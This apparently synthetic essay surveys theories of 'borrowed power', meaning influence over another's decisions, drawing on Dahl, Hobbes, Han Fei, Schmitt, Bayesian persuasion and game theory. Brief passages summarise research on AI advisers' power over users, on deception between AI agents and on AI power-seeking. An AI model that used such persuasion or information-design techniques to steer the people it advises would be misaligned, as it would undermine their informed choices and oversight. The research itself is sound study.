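# Borrowed power: how influence over another's actions becomes standing of one's own

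## What borrowed power is and how it differs from capability

Borrowed power is the part of an actor's effect on outcomes that would vanish if another actor stopped responding to the first. Suppose a committee decides by majority vote, and one member usually votes as a non-voting adviser recommends. When the other members split evenly, that member's vote settles the matter, so the adviser can bring about a result that the committee's rules give an adviser no means to produce. A minister whose advice a ruler listens to also has borrowed power, as does an AI system whose recommendations people follow.

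The counterpart of borrowed power is intrinsic capability, which is what an actor can bring about by its own actions whether or not others respond. The member's intrinsic capability is one vote, and the adviser has none. In this example, the adviser is the influencer, the actor that shapes another's choices. The member is the decider, the actor that makes those choices and whose actions produce the outcome.

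Standing is how well an actor can expect to do in an interaction, and how much its preferences weigh in the result. Borrowed power does not guarantee standing. A voting member may follow an adviser only on technical points where the adviser has no stake, so the advice changes votes but leaves the adviser no better off. The central question is whether influence over another's actions becomes standing of one's own, and there are three broad views. The first is that steering another's choices is already power in its own right. The second is that power someone else can withhold is not one's own. The third is that power depends on dependence, so the adviser is powerful to the extent that the member needs the advice and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

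### Cutting the response

An actor's borrowed power is the part of its effect that would disappear if the decider stopped responding to the actor and everything else stayed the same. In the committee, the adviser would still attend and speak, and the other members would vote as before, but the member would vote as if the adviser's words had no bearing on the matter. The adviser would then have no effect, so all of the adviser's power is borrowed. For a member who both argues well and votes, only part of it is. If her colleagues stopped listening, she would lose the votes her speeches used to win but keep her own.

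Borrowed power is measured against what the decider would have done otherwise, so agreement alone proves little. If the member would have backed the proposal anyway, the recommendation changed nothing. Whether power counts as borrowed also depends on whose response we imagine removing. A member's vote is intrinsic capability relative to a colleague, because it still counts if the colleague stops listening. But the vote has no effect if the officials who carry out the committee's decisions stop doing so, which makes it borrowed relative to them.

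*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) formalizes the same idea in a mathematical model of an AI adviser that can only send messages to a person. It defines the adviser's power as the largest change the adviser could cause in what the person does and where the person ends up, compared with the person following a default course. Oberman requires this measure to be zero when the messages have no causal effect, and to equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies. If the person follows the message in a fraction ε of cases, the adviser can change the probability of any event by at most ε in a single step. For example, when ε is 0.3, advice can raise an event's probability in one step from 10% to at most 37% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100%).

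Oberman's example is a driver who asks for directions and either takes the recommended turn or drives the route already in mind. The model leaves out a third response, in which the driver infers from an odd recommendation that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. The plain test also counts that response as an effect of the advice, because the driver would not have made the detour without the message. The test therefore includes some effects that the adviser did not intend and that add nothing to the adviser's standing.

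The metaphor of borrowing is old. USC Digital Folklore Archives' *The Fox Borrows the Tiger's Power* records a Chinese folk tale that goes back at least to the *Stratagems of the Warring States*, a collection of ancient political anecdotes. Printculture's *Remember the Gruffalo!* translates the passage, in which a tiger catches a fox. The fox says that Heaven has made it chief of the animals, and invites the tiger to walk behind it and watch the others run. The animals run from the tiger, who believes they are running from the fox. The minister Jiang Yi tells this story to a king who has asked whether the northerners really fear his commander, Zhao Xixie. Jiang Yi answers that they fear the king's army. The fox would have no effect on the other animals if the tiger stopped following it.

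### Terms from game theory

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which the result for each of several actors depends on what the others choose. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation it might meet. A payoff is a number representing how good a result is for a player. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

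Suppose the adviser in the earlier example knows more about the proposals than the member does and wants roughly what the member wants. In one equilibrium, the adviser recommends honestly and the member follows. In another, the adviser makes the same recommendation whatever the facts are, and the member ignores it. Neither gains by changing course alone, because the member has no reason to follow a recommendation that carries no information, and the adviser has no reason to give honest advice that the member will ignore. The rules, knowledge and preferences are the same in both equilibria, yet the adviser has plenty of borrowed power in the first and none in the second. A list of what an actor knows and is allowed to do therefore does not show how much borrowed power the actor has.

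An agent is a party that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. AI researchers also use "agent" more loosely, for any AI system that acts towards a goal. Both senses apply to the AI systems in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In one setting, two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time, each for a different user. In another, two AI research agents share a forum and work for a single principal. An assistant that talks its counterpart into a worse slot moves value from one user to the other, whereas a research agent that misleads the other harms the principal they share.

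### Routes of influence

Smith and colleagues define influence as changing a target's behaviour indirectly, through the target's reasoning and decisions, which physical force would bypass. They distinguish persuasion, deception and coercion by what happens in the target's decision.

In persuasion, the influencer supplies information, arguments or framings that lead the target to prefer the requested action. For example, the adviser shows the member that a proposal will cost twice what the member thought. In deception, the adviser makes up the figure. The target still reasons, but from a false premise. The influencer must also be able to spot what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent, skills that an honest persuader does not need.

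Coercion changes the penalties attached to a target's choices without changing the target's beliefs about the proposal. Rewards also change incentives, but Smith and colleagues count only threatened or imposed penalties as coercion. The economist Samuel Bowles, quoted in *Power relations in Game Theory* (2023), gives a sufficient condition for power based on sanctions. A has power over B if A can use or threaten sanctions to influence B's actions in A's interest, while B cannot do the same to A. When each side can threaten the other, this condition does not settle who has power.

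Another route is delegated authority, in which the decider lets the influencer act in its name and third parties then obey the influencer as they would obey the decider. A committee that lets its adviser sign letters on its behalf gives the adviser this kind of power.

These routes differ in what remains when the response stops. An adviser who persuaded or deceived has no power left once the member stops listening, but one who made threats can still carry them out. That ability is intrinsic capability, at least when it needs nobody else's help, and only the member's compliance was borrowed. Delegated authority is harder to classify because it depends on both the decider's willingness to let someone act in its name and everyone else's obedience. If the decider withdraws that permission, the others may or may not stop obeying.

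### Han Fei's ministers and Schmitt's antechamber

Han Fei, a prince of the small Chinese state of Han in the third century BCE, wrote the *Han Feizi*, a handbook for rulers. In the chapter *The Two Handles* he writes that a ruler controls his ministers by punishment and favour alone. Crafty ministers therefore coax the ruler into letting them punish the men they hate and reward the men they like. Once the ruler hands out rewards and punishments on their advice, the people fear the ministers, flock to them and hold the ruler in contempt. Han Fei compares this to a tiger that discards its claws and teeth and lets a dog use them.

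He gives two cases. Tian Chang, a minister in the state of Qi, asked the ruler for titles and stipends, which he gave to other ministers, and he used an extra-large measure when giving grain to the common people. In 481 BCE he assassinated the ruler, Duke Jian. In the state of Song, the minister Zihan suggested that the ruler keep the popular task of giving rewards and leave the hated punishments to Zihan. The ruler agreed, and Zihan came to intimidate him.

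At first the minister has power only because the ruler grants his requests. As the people learn that their hopes and fears depend on the minister, they begin responding to him directly, and by then it is too late for the ruler to refuse him. In Jiang Yi's fable, the power stays the tiger's, because the tiger keeps its claws and can end the arrangement by walking away from the fox, while Han Fei's tiger has given up its claws.

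The chapter's examples show that lent authority can escape the lender's control, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Pines (2013) notes in *Submerged by Absolute Power* that subordinates murdered only six rulers in the whole Warring States period, when Han Fei lived, compared with well over fifty in the preceding age. Pines suspects that Han Fei, who was looking for a post, hoped to win a ruler's trust by frightening him.

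Han Fei's remedy was for the ruler to keep both handles himself and to reward or punish each minister according to whether his results matched his proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* describes this in detail, along with a warning by an earlier thinker, Shen Buhai, about the minister who seizes the government by limiting what the ruler sees and hears. Pines finds a gap in the remedy, which is that the ruler needs reliable reports to judge results, and the ministers supply those reports.

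Han Fei himself died because a minister had this kind of access to a king, if the traditional biography is right. In Watson's retelling in *Han Feizi*, the king of Qin admired Han Fei's writings and received him with delight. The king's minister Li Si, once Han Fei's fellow student, persuaded the king to hand Han Fei over for investigation and then sent poison to the prison. Han Fei could not get word to the king, who later regretted the decision.

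The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote a dialogue in 1954 on power and access to the ruler, published in Russian as *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* (2007). Schmitt argues that even the most absolute monarch has to rely on reports and advisers, and can take in only a small fraction of the truths and falsehoods around him. Anyone who informs the ruler, whether minister or valet, therefore already has a share in his power. An antechamber forms around every seat of power, with a corridor leading to the ruler's ear, and the more power is concentrated at the top, the harder people fight over the corridor. Rulers who try to escape this dependence only become dependent in new ways. Frederick the Great came to distrust everyone except his valet Fredersdorf, who became an influential man.

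Schmitt's best example is Bismarck's letter of resignation of March 1890. The chancellor and the young Kaiser Wilhelm II disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt reads the letter as mainly a dispute over procedure. Bismarck claimed the right to talk to anyone he liked, but denied that the Kaiser had the right to hear a minister's report without Bismarck present.

Schmitt had his own reasons for stressing how little the ruler controls and how much depends on access. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, connects the dialogue with Schmitt's interrogations at Nuremberg and reads it partly as a defence, because Schmitt wanted the Americans to see him as an intellectual who had no access to power. The dialogue never mentions Hitler. Schmitt's argument also treats access too readily as power. A courtier changes nothing if he tells the king what three others have already told him, or if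 the king has already made up his mind. Access gives an opportunity to influence the ruler, but how much power it brings depends on what the ruler would have done without that informant.

Schmitt's point is stronger when the informant controls which questions reach the decision-maker. Cho, in *Arthur Bradley, 'Staging Sovereignty'*, quotes a recent version of it, in which the trusted counsellor comes to decide which matters are the sovereign's to decide.

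### Established terms, and the case of AI agents

"Borrowed power" has no standard technical definition, and no single theory covers it, but several established terms cover parts of it. Political theorists use "agenda control" for control over which questions come up for decision, and "domination" for subjection to another's arbitrary will, whether or not that will is exercised. Sociologists speak of dependence. Richard Emerson, whose 1962 work is the starting point for *A theory on power in networks* (2015), held that power belongs to a relation rather than a person, so "X has power" is meaningless until one adds over whom. Computer scientists have turned the idea into dependence networks, which are graphs showing which agents need which others to reach their goals. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) uses these networks to study how agents form groups.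 Economists of organizations distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

The test is closest to the definition that *Power relations in Game Theory* calls behaviourist, which equates power with its visible effects on other people's decisions. Dependence and domination both differ from power in this sense. A member may follow an adviser out of habit without needing the advice, and a master who never gives an order still dominates.

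Influence can run both ways between a person and an AI agent. When someone asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, the person is the influencer and the assistant is the decider, because the result depends on the assistant following instructions. When the assistant recommends a time and the person accepts it without checking the calendar, the roles are reversed. Both can happen within a minute, and each direction must be tested separately.

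*Automatic Authorities* (2024) regards dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude as pretty clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. It argues that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. The last condition is the easiest to contest for a commercial product, because a company that can retrain or withdraw its system at will may be the one with power over the user.

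## The view that steering another's choices is power in its own right

An adviser whose recommendation settles a committee's vote changes the result as surely as a member who casts one. On this view, that is enough for the adviser to have power, even though other people cast the votes. The best argument for the view is that hardly anyone would count as powerful under a stricter standard. A king, for example, rarely arrests people himself, and if his power included only what he could do unaided, he would be about as powerful as any other man.

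### Hobbes on friends, servants and reputation

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes counted other people's help as a form of power. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future apparent good. Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others, which he calls instrumental, are acquired and then used to acquire more, such as riches, reputation and friends. Hobbes writes that servants and friends are power, "for they are strengths united."

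Hobbes argues that a reputation for power is itself power, because people who need protection attach themselves to a man they believe is strong, and their support makes him strong. He compares power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes. He rates scientific knowledge as only a small power, because few people understand it well enough to recognise it in someone else.

Hobbes had earlier held nearly the opposite view. Field (2014) argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that in Hobbes's political works of 1640 and 1642, a person's power consists of faculties of body and mind, while friends and riches matter only as signs of those faculties or channels for them. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes measured a man's worth by what he could achieve unaided. In *Leviathan*, a man's worth is a price that depends on what others need and how they judge him, so a good general is worth a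 great deal in wartime and much less in peace. On Field's reading, Hobbes came to see that people in society get things done mainly through the help or forbearance of others. Deference is just as useful to someone who receives it by mistake as to someone who deserves it. Few other scholars detect this change of mind, but *Leviathan* clearly counts friends and reputation as power.

Field applies the point to Hobbes's sovereign, who has no overwhelming strength as a private person. Soldiers, guards, judges and executioners carry out his orders because each expects the others to do the same. People who disobey him face real punishment, although the power behind it consists entirely of other people's responses. Almost all of the sovereign's power is therefore borrowed, and if borrowed power did not count as power, nobody would have the power to rule.

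The case of the sovereign shows that borrowed power can be as real as any other, but an adviser's power may be much less secure. A soldier who stops obeying the sovereign has to fear everyone who still obeys. An adviser with a single listener has no such protection, and loses all power when that listener loses interest. Hobbes distinguishes the combined power of a commonwealth, which depends on one will, from that of a faction, which depends on the will of each member.

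### Dahl's definition and Harsanyi's costs

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the view its standard definition: A's power over B is the extent to which A can make B act in a way that B otherwise would not. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them because they would have done it anyway. A police officer who directs traffic left at a junction where most cars go straight does have power over the drivers.

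Dahl measures power as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98.

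Under the definition, A can have power without producing the outcome directly. Dahl describes a company whose president announces new policies, which the top officials obey at once. An investigation then finds that the head of the sales department suggested every one of these policies to the president. Dahl uses the case to show that a record of who took a position first can reveal who is running things. But the order of events is not enough to prove it, because the president might have adopted the same policies without the suggestions.

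This problem becomes serious when researchers try to apply the definition. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by comparing how the Senate voted when each senator favored a measure with how it voted when he opposed it. No record existed of what the senators had done before each vote, so the researchers used each senator's own vote instead. A senator who took no position and joined the winning side would look extremely powerful by this measure. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. An adviser who guesses what a ruler already wants and recommends it would get the same undeserved score.

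The economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure of A's power over B should include more than changes in B's behaviour. It should also include what A gives up to acquire or use the power, which he calls its costs, and what B would lose by refusing, which he calls its strength. If two lobbyists each raise the chance of a senator's vote by 0.3, but one does it with a phone call and the other with a year of favours, the first lobbyist's power is more useful. Dahl's threat is stronger if Jones needs the course to graduate than if he can easily drop it. Harsanyi developed a separate measure, based on game theory, for cases in which each side can put pressure on the other.

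### The prosecutor and the judge

Threats work by changing what B stands to lose. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how far a speaker can steer a listener using only information, when the listener is fully rational and knows exactly what the speaker is trying to do. "Bayesian" means that the listener revises beliefs by the rules of probability.

In their main example, a prosecutor and a judge both start out believing that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and must by law report the full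 result.

Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is below her threshold. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a less accurate investigation, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones, or another 30. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent.

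The table compares these investigations with a more cautious one, which incriminates only two innocent defendants in seven.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully accurate | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| More cautious | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The judge follows the evidence because it is honest, even though the prosecutor chose it for his own purposes. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so she would be wrong equally often whether she acquitted or convicted them all. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the options are equally good. A prosecutor who did not want to rely on that assumption could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.

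The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions. Evidence can raise the judge's belief in guilt in some cases and lower it in others, but her beliefs must still average 30%, because that is the true share of guilty defendants. She convicts only if her belief is at least 50%, and 60% is the largest share of cases that can reach 50% while the average stays at 30%. To get 60 convictions, the prosecutor has to let her belief fall to zero in the other 40 cases. He loses no convictions by doing so, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

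The prosecutor never has the power to convict anyone. If the judge ignored the results, she would convict nobody, so his effect on the verdicts is entirely borrowed. He makes no threats, pays no bribes and tells no lies. His design leads to the conviction of 30 innocent people whom a fully accurate investigation would have cleared.

Dahl's and Harsanyi's measures also give different results in this example. By Dahl's measure the prosecutor has a lot of power, because his investigation raises the probability of conviction from zero to 0.6. By Harsanyi's measure the strength of that power is zero, because the judge would lose nothing by refusing to convict. The more cautious investigation produces fewer convictions, but the judge would now lose by refusing, because acquitting all 50 incriminated defendants would be wrong in 30 cases and convicting them all would be wrong in only 20. An influencer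 can thus give up some influence to make the rest more secure.

### What the prosecutor needs

The result depends on the prosecutor being bound to the investigation he has chosen and to reporting what it finds. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) shows that persuasion fails completely when a speaker always wants the same action and can say anything without penalty. He will say whatever produces that action, and a rational listener, knowing this, learns nothing from his words. A prosecutor who could invent results would therefore get no convictions.

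Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that real institutions often impose the constraint. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register trials before they enrol patients. The prosecutor doesn't have to reveal everything, as long as the judge knows what the prosecutor investigated and can verify whatever he reports. Without such a constraint, the model still gives an upper limit, because no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more than 60 convictions.

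Credibility can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that issues reports to influence how much a firm invests. A weaker bank has less influence because the firm stops taking its reports at face value. Little accepts that a small chance of cheating barely changes the results, and thinks the assumption of commitment suits lasting arrangements, such as a media outlet's general guidance on slant. He thinks it fits election campaigns poorly, since politicians can hardly promise not to exaggerate. Overall, he judges the insights from this family of models to be mainly technical so far.

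The prosecutor's power also depends on the judge's decision being all or nothing. If she imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be 30% of the maximum whatever investigation he chose. Because she instead convicts above a threshold, he can design the investigation to produce just enough evidence for each conviction and no evidence of guilt in the cases that end in acquittal.

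The prosecutor must also know how certain the judge needs to be to convict. Robertson points out that judges probably regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions, only three more than he would get if she knew the truth. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he does not underestimate her aversion. If he aims for 50% certainty and she requires 60%, she acquits everyone.

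A new prosecutor may not know the share of guilty defendants either. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines one who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all designed their investigations to maximise convictions, only half of those convicted were guilty, and the true share of guilty defendants is 20%. A new prosecutor who assumed 40% would incriminate far too many innocent people, and the judge would stop convicting. Outside a courtroom, even the set of possible states of the world may be unclear. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post that applies the model to worries about persuasive AI, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expects that in most cases nobody could define it.

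The judge's other sources of information matter most. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an incriminating result leaves her exactly undecided, so even a little more evidence would help her. Suppose she can order an independent test that never clears a guilty person and clears half of the innocent. If the prosecutor has not foreseen this, the test clears 15 of the 30 innocent people he incriminated, and convictions fall to 45. If he has foreseen it, he can incriminate 60 innocent people instead of 30. The test then clears 30 of them, and the judge again convicts 60 defendants, half of them guilty.

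A stronger test ends the prosecutor's borrowed power. If it clears four innocent people in five, only 14 innocent defendants remain alongside the 30 guilty ones. The judge now convicts all 44 without hearing from the prosecutor. He may still present evidence, but nothing he reports can increase the number of convictions.

Those who regard steering as power can accept all of this. They answer that conditions such as the judge's freedom to refuse determine how much power the prosecutor has, and that all power has conditions. Dahl's police officer can direct traffic only if the drivers see him and recognise the uniform. A committee member's vote decides the outcome only if the others are evenly split. On Field's reading of *Leviathan*, even bodily strength is useful only as long as other people do not get in the way.

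The answer is partly convincing, but the result also depends on who sets the conditions. In the model, the prosecutor commits himself first, and the judge then decides as best she can on the evidence he gives her. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that if she could commit in advance to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, she could force him to reveal everything. Every verdict would then be correct, and he would get 30 convictions. His extra 30 convictions therefore depend on her inability to make that commitment, as well as on his skill in choosing evidence.

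### Whose interest the change serves

Dahl's definition covers changes in behaviour whether or not they benefit the influencer. In his example, a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request always causes the boy to go swimming instead. The father's score on Dahl's measure is −1. Dahl is willing to call this negative power, but admits that people do not ordinarily think of it as power.

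De Luca's *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) finds the same gap in several later definitions. Under Pranab Bardhan's, for example, A has power over B if A can alter the game so that B's equilibrium outcome changes, even if the change doesn't benefit A. De Luca contrasts these with Bowles's sanctions-based definition, which requires the change to benefit A. The objection is that influence without benefit is not power. A weather forecaster changes what thousands of people wear each morning, but it would be odd to call the forecaster powerful for that reason.

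Hobbes is closer to Bowles than to Dahl on this point, because he defines power as a means to the holder's own apparent good. Some AI safety research similarly treats power as something that helps with a wide range of goals. Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no such notion can rank all of an agent's options unless one knows something about what the agent wants. If power means usefulness, whether an adviser gains power from a particular listener can depend on what the adviser wants.

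Defenders of the broader view have a good reply to Bowles's definition. The definition states a sufficient condition for power, so a case that doesn't meet it may still involve power. It also covers only sanctions, whereas the prosecutor relies on information. He cannot punish the judge, yet he gets many more convictions than he otherwise would, which is what he wants.

The more general reply is that having power is different from benefiting from it. A police officer who sends traffic left has power over the drivers but gains nothing from the turn, and a rich person who wastes money was still rich. De Luca's own models include cases in which influence leaves its holders worse off. In one, four peasants sell their labour to a landowner, and the hourly wage falls as they offer more hours. When two of them form a union and take each other's interests into account, they work less and the wage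 rises. But the gains go to the other two, and the union members end up with less than before. *Power relations in Game Theory* also reports cases in which a player does better by obeying another.

This reply preserves the claim that steering is power, but it separates power from standing. The prosecutor benefits from his influence only because, in the model, he values convictions. If he did not care about the verdict, he could run the same investigation, produce the same 60 convictions and be no better off. Similarly, a forecaster who buys shares in an umbrella company has no more influence than before but can now profit from it, at least until the public learns of the shares and starts to doubt the forecasts.

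## The view that power others can withhold is not one's own

The forecaster's profits last only while the public believes the forecasts, and the public can stop believing at any time. Some theorists conclude that this influence was never the forecaster's own power. On this strict view, an actor has only the power it can exercise against other people's will, and anything more comes from their goodwill or from luck. The committee's adviser would then have no power, because one member could end the arrangement by ceasing to listen.

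### Barry and Dowding on power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry asked in the title of a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions before criticising the approach. An actor's luck is its chance of getting its way if it does nothing, and its decisiveness is how much that chance rises if it tries. Suppose an adviser wants the ruler to build a road, and the ruler would build it with probability 0.6 if the adviser said nothing and 0.9 if the adviser recommended it. The adviser's luck is 0.6 and the adviser's decisiveness is 0.3, so luck accounts for two-thirds of the adviser's chance of getting the road.

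Decisiveness resembles Dahl's measure of power, but Barry also asks how decisive the actor would be if other people wanted different things. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. Under a ruler who hates roads, the adviser's recommendation might make no difference, but a minister whose signature is legally required could block a road under any ruler. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful, and luck of this kind can end without any change in the party that has it.

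The political scientist Keith Dowding built this idea into his definition of power, which is the probability that an actor gets what it wants if it acts, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other actors prefer. By this definition, the adviser's power stays the same when a friendly ruler gives way to a hostile one, although the adviser's luck and decisiveness may change. To tell power from mere luck in practice, Dowding suggests seeing whether an actor can respond when someone challenges its interests. He argues that capitalists in a democracy often enjoy "systematic luck", because politicians who need a healthy economy before the next election look after business without being asked.

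Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains very little when the same people keep having it. Capitalists constrain politicians by deciding where to invest, and how far they can do so depends on past political choices, as a comparison of Scandinavia with other capitalist countries shows. Lukes and Haglund also object to Dowding's claim that people sometimes gain a reputation through luck, since people build reputations by what they do. This objection has some force for advisers. Someone who has given a ruler good advice for twenty years has earned a hearing, and calling that luck would be misleading. But the ruler can still stop listening tomorrow, and on the strict view that is enough to show that the power is not the adviser's own.

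The philosopher Peter Morriss's account of power as an ability further supports the view. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) quotes his definition of power as the capacity "to effect outcomes". Effecting an outcome means accomplishing it, not just causing it. A man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar may cause a thief to rob him, but he has not exercised power over the thief. A person can also have an ability without using it. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025), a farmer leaves her rainmaking machine idle on a day when it rains anyway. She still had the power to ensure rain, because the machine works on dry days. An adviser whom the ruler heeds only when he already agrees lacks such power, as would a farmer whose machine worked only in wet weather.

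However, Morriss's definition does not settle the dispute, because it leaves open whether an ability may include other people's cooperation. An adviser whose listener reliably obeys could therefore have power too. Defending the strict view requires a reason to exclude that cooperation, and the best one comes from an argument about freedom.

### The slave with a kind master

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) takes from Roman thought the idea that free people can make a standard range of choices under the protection of the law, whatever others want them to do. Slaves were the clearest example of people who lacked this freedom, however much latitude their masters allowed. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit says the Romans considered even the slave of a kindly, gentle master unfree, simply because he had a master.

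IEET's *Freedom*, a commentary on Pettit's work, explains the argument through Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Wollstonecraft described wives who ingratiated themselves with their husbands at a time when a wife could act only with her husband's permission. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, a wife could become free by charming her husband until he never wanted to say no. Pettit finds this absurd, because the husband would still have all his control over her.

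A court favourite is in much the same position as these wives. The favourite may have enormous influence, but keeping it depends on pleasing the ruler, which affects what the favourite dares to recommend. If an adviser drops every proposal the ruler might dislike, the ruler will accept nearly all the rest. The adviser will then look powerful, even though the ruler's preferences have shaped the advice more than the advice has shaped the ruler's decisions. This is the strongest point for the strict view, because it shows that the ruler's ability to refuse can matter even if the ruler never does.

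Still, Pettit's argument is about freedom, and an unfree person can have power over others. A slave who manages an estate for an absent master may give orders to dozens of people. Pettit also treats independence as a matter of degree. In the modern republican theories he describes, any domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent.

### What an actor can guarantee

Game theory has a measure that matches the strict view closely. A player's guaranteed value is the best result it can secure whatever the others do. To find it, take each of the player's strategies in turn, work out the worst payoff that the other players could cause, and choose the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. In symbols, the guaranteed value of player *i* is

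max over sᵢ of [ min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ],

where sᵢ is a strategy of player *i*, s₋ᵢ is a combination of strategies for everyone else, and uᵢ is player *i*'s payoff.

In a game with one adviser and one decider, the adviser recommends either honestly or carelessly, and the decider either follows the recommendation or ignores it. The adviser wants only influence, and so gets 1 if the decider follows the recommendation and 0 if not. The decider gets 2 from following honest advice, 0 from following careless advice, and 1 from ignoring the adviser. Each cell of the table gives the adviser's payoff and then the decider's.

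| | Decider follows | Decider ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is honest | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Adviser is careless | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The decider can ignore the adviser whatever the adviser does, so the adviser's worst payoff is 0 in both rows and its guaranteed value is 0. The decider's guaranteed value is 1, because ignoring the adviser always yields 1. Yet there is an equilibrium where the adviser is honest and the decider follows the advice, which gives the adviser 1 and the decider 2. If the adviser is honest and the decider follows the advice 19 times out of 20, the adviser averages 0.95, but its guaranteed value is still 0.

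Suppose the adviser could instead publish the proposal independently, for a certain payoff of 0.3. This fallback would raise the adviser's guaranteed value to 0.3, and only the other 0.65 of the adviser's average would depend on the decider.

Guaranteed value is a harsh standard because it assumes that the others will do their worst even when this hurts them too. A decider who ignores honest advice in this game gives up half of its own payoff to hurt the adviser. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), by two AI safety researchers writing under their forum names, illustrates the problem with a member of a project team. The member does best if the others carry out every request and worst if they sabotage everything, but colleagues usually have their own goals and do neither. TurnTrout at first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone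 else's best efforts. He dropped this idea in favour of measuring how well one could do given the other players' strategies.

In midco and TurnTrout's chess example, two beginners are playing, and each could win by playing perfectly because the other will make mistakes. If a draw counts as a win for Black, as they assume, only one side can force a win against a perfect opponent. Measuring power by guaranteed value would therefore assign the other player none, even though a little skill would be enough to win this game.

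### Hume on opinion

The main objection to the strict view is that it would leave almost nobody with power, as Hobbes's sovereign has already illustrated. Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* begins with how easily a few people govern many. He argues that since "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects against their will, but he had to lead his praetorian guards by their opinion. Hume uses "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government serves the general interest, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property.

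Hume argues that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. One man's bodily strength reaches only a short way, so nobody would have reason to fear him if his authority had no other source. The rest of his power depends on what people believe about him, or on what they presume others believe. Rewards can also strengthen a ruler's hold on particular people, but people look to him for rewards only if they already think he has authority or will gain it.

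The guaranteed value of Hume's emperor is therefore close to zero. If everyone else in the empire did whatever was worst for him, he would have only what he could take with his own hands. The minister whose signature the law requires is no better off, since a missing signature stops a road only if the builders care about it. Lukes and Haglund make the related point that a judge can sentence a defendant because other people accept the rules that define a judge's office, whatever the judge personally wants.

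Hume's argument defeats the simplest form of the strict view, because a notion of power on which emperors and generals have hardly more than anyone else cannot help explain who governs. But an emperor may still be much more secure than an adviser, so defenders of the strict view can claim instead that power must survive a reasonable amount of refusal. They then need to say how much refusal is reasonable.

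### Power with other people's help

Abizadeh's work on the grammar of power defines an agent's social power as its capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. The committee's adviser acts with the assistance of the member who listens and despite the resistance of those who vote the other way, and so can get a result against the will of half the committee but not against the will of that one member. A definition that requires power to work "against others' will" therefore has to specify whose will.

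Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, would go further and remove resistance from the definition. He defines an agent's social power as the capacity to bring about an outcome with some people's help and thereby affect others, whether or not they object. On either definition, an actor who needs help can still have power.

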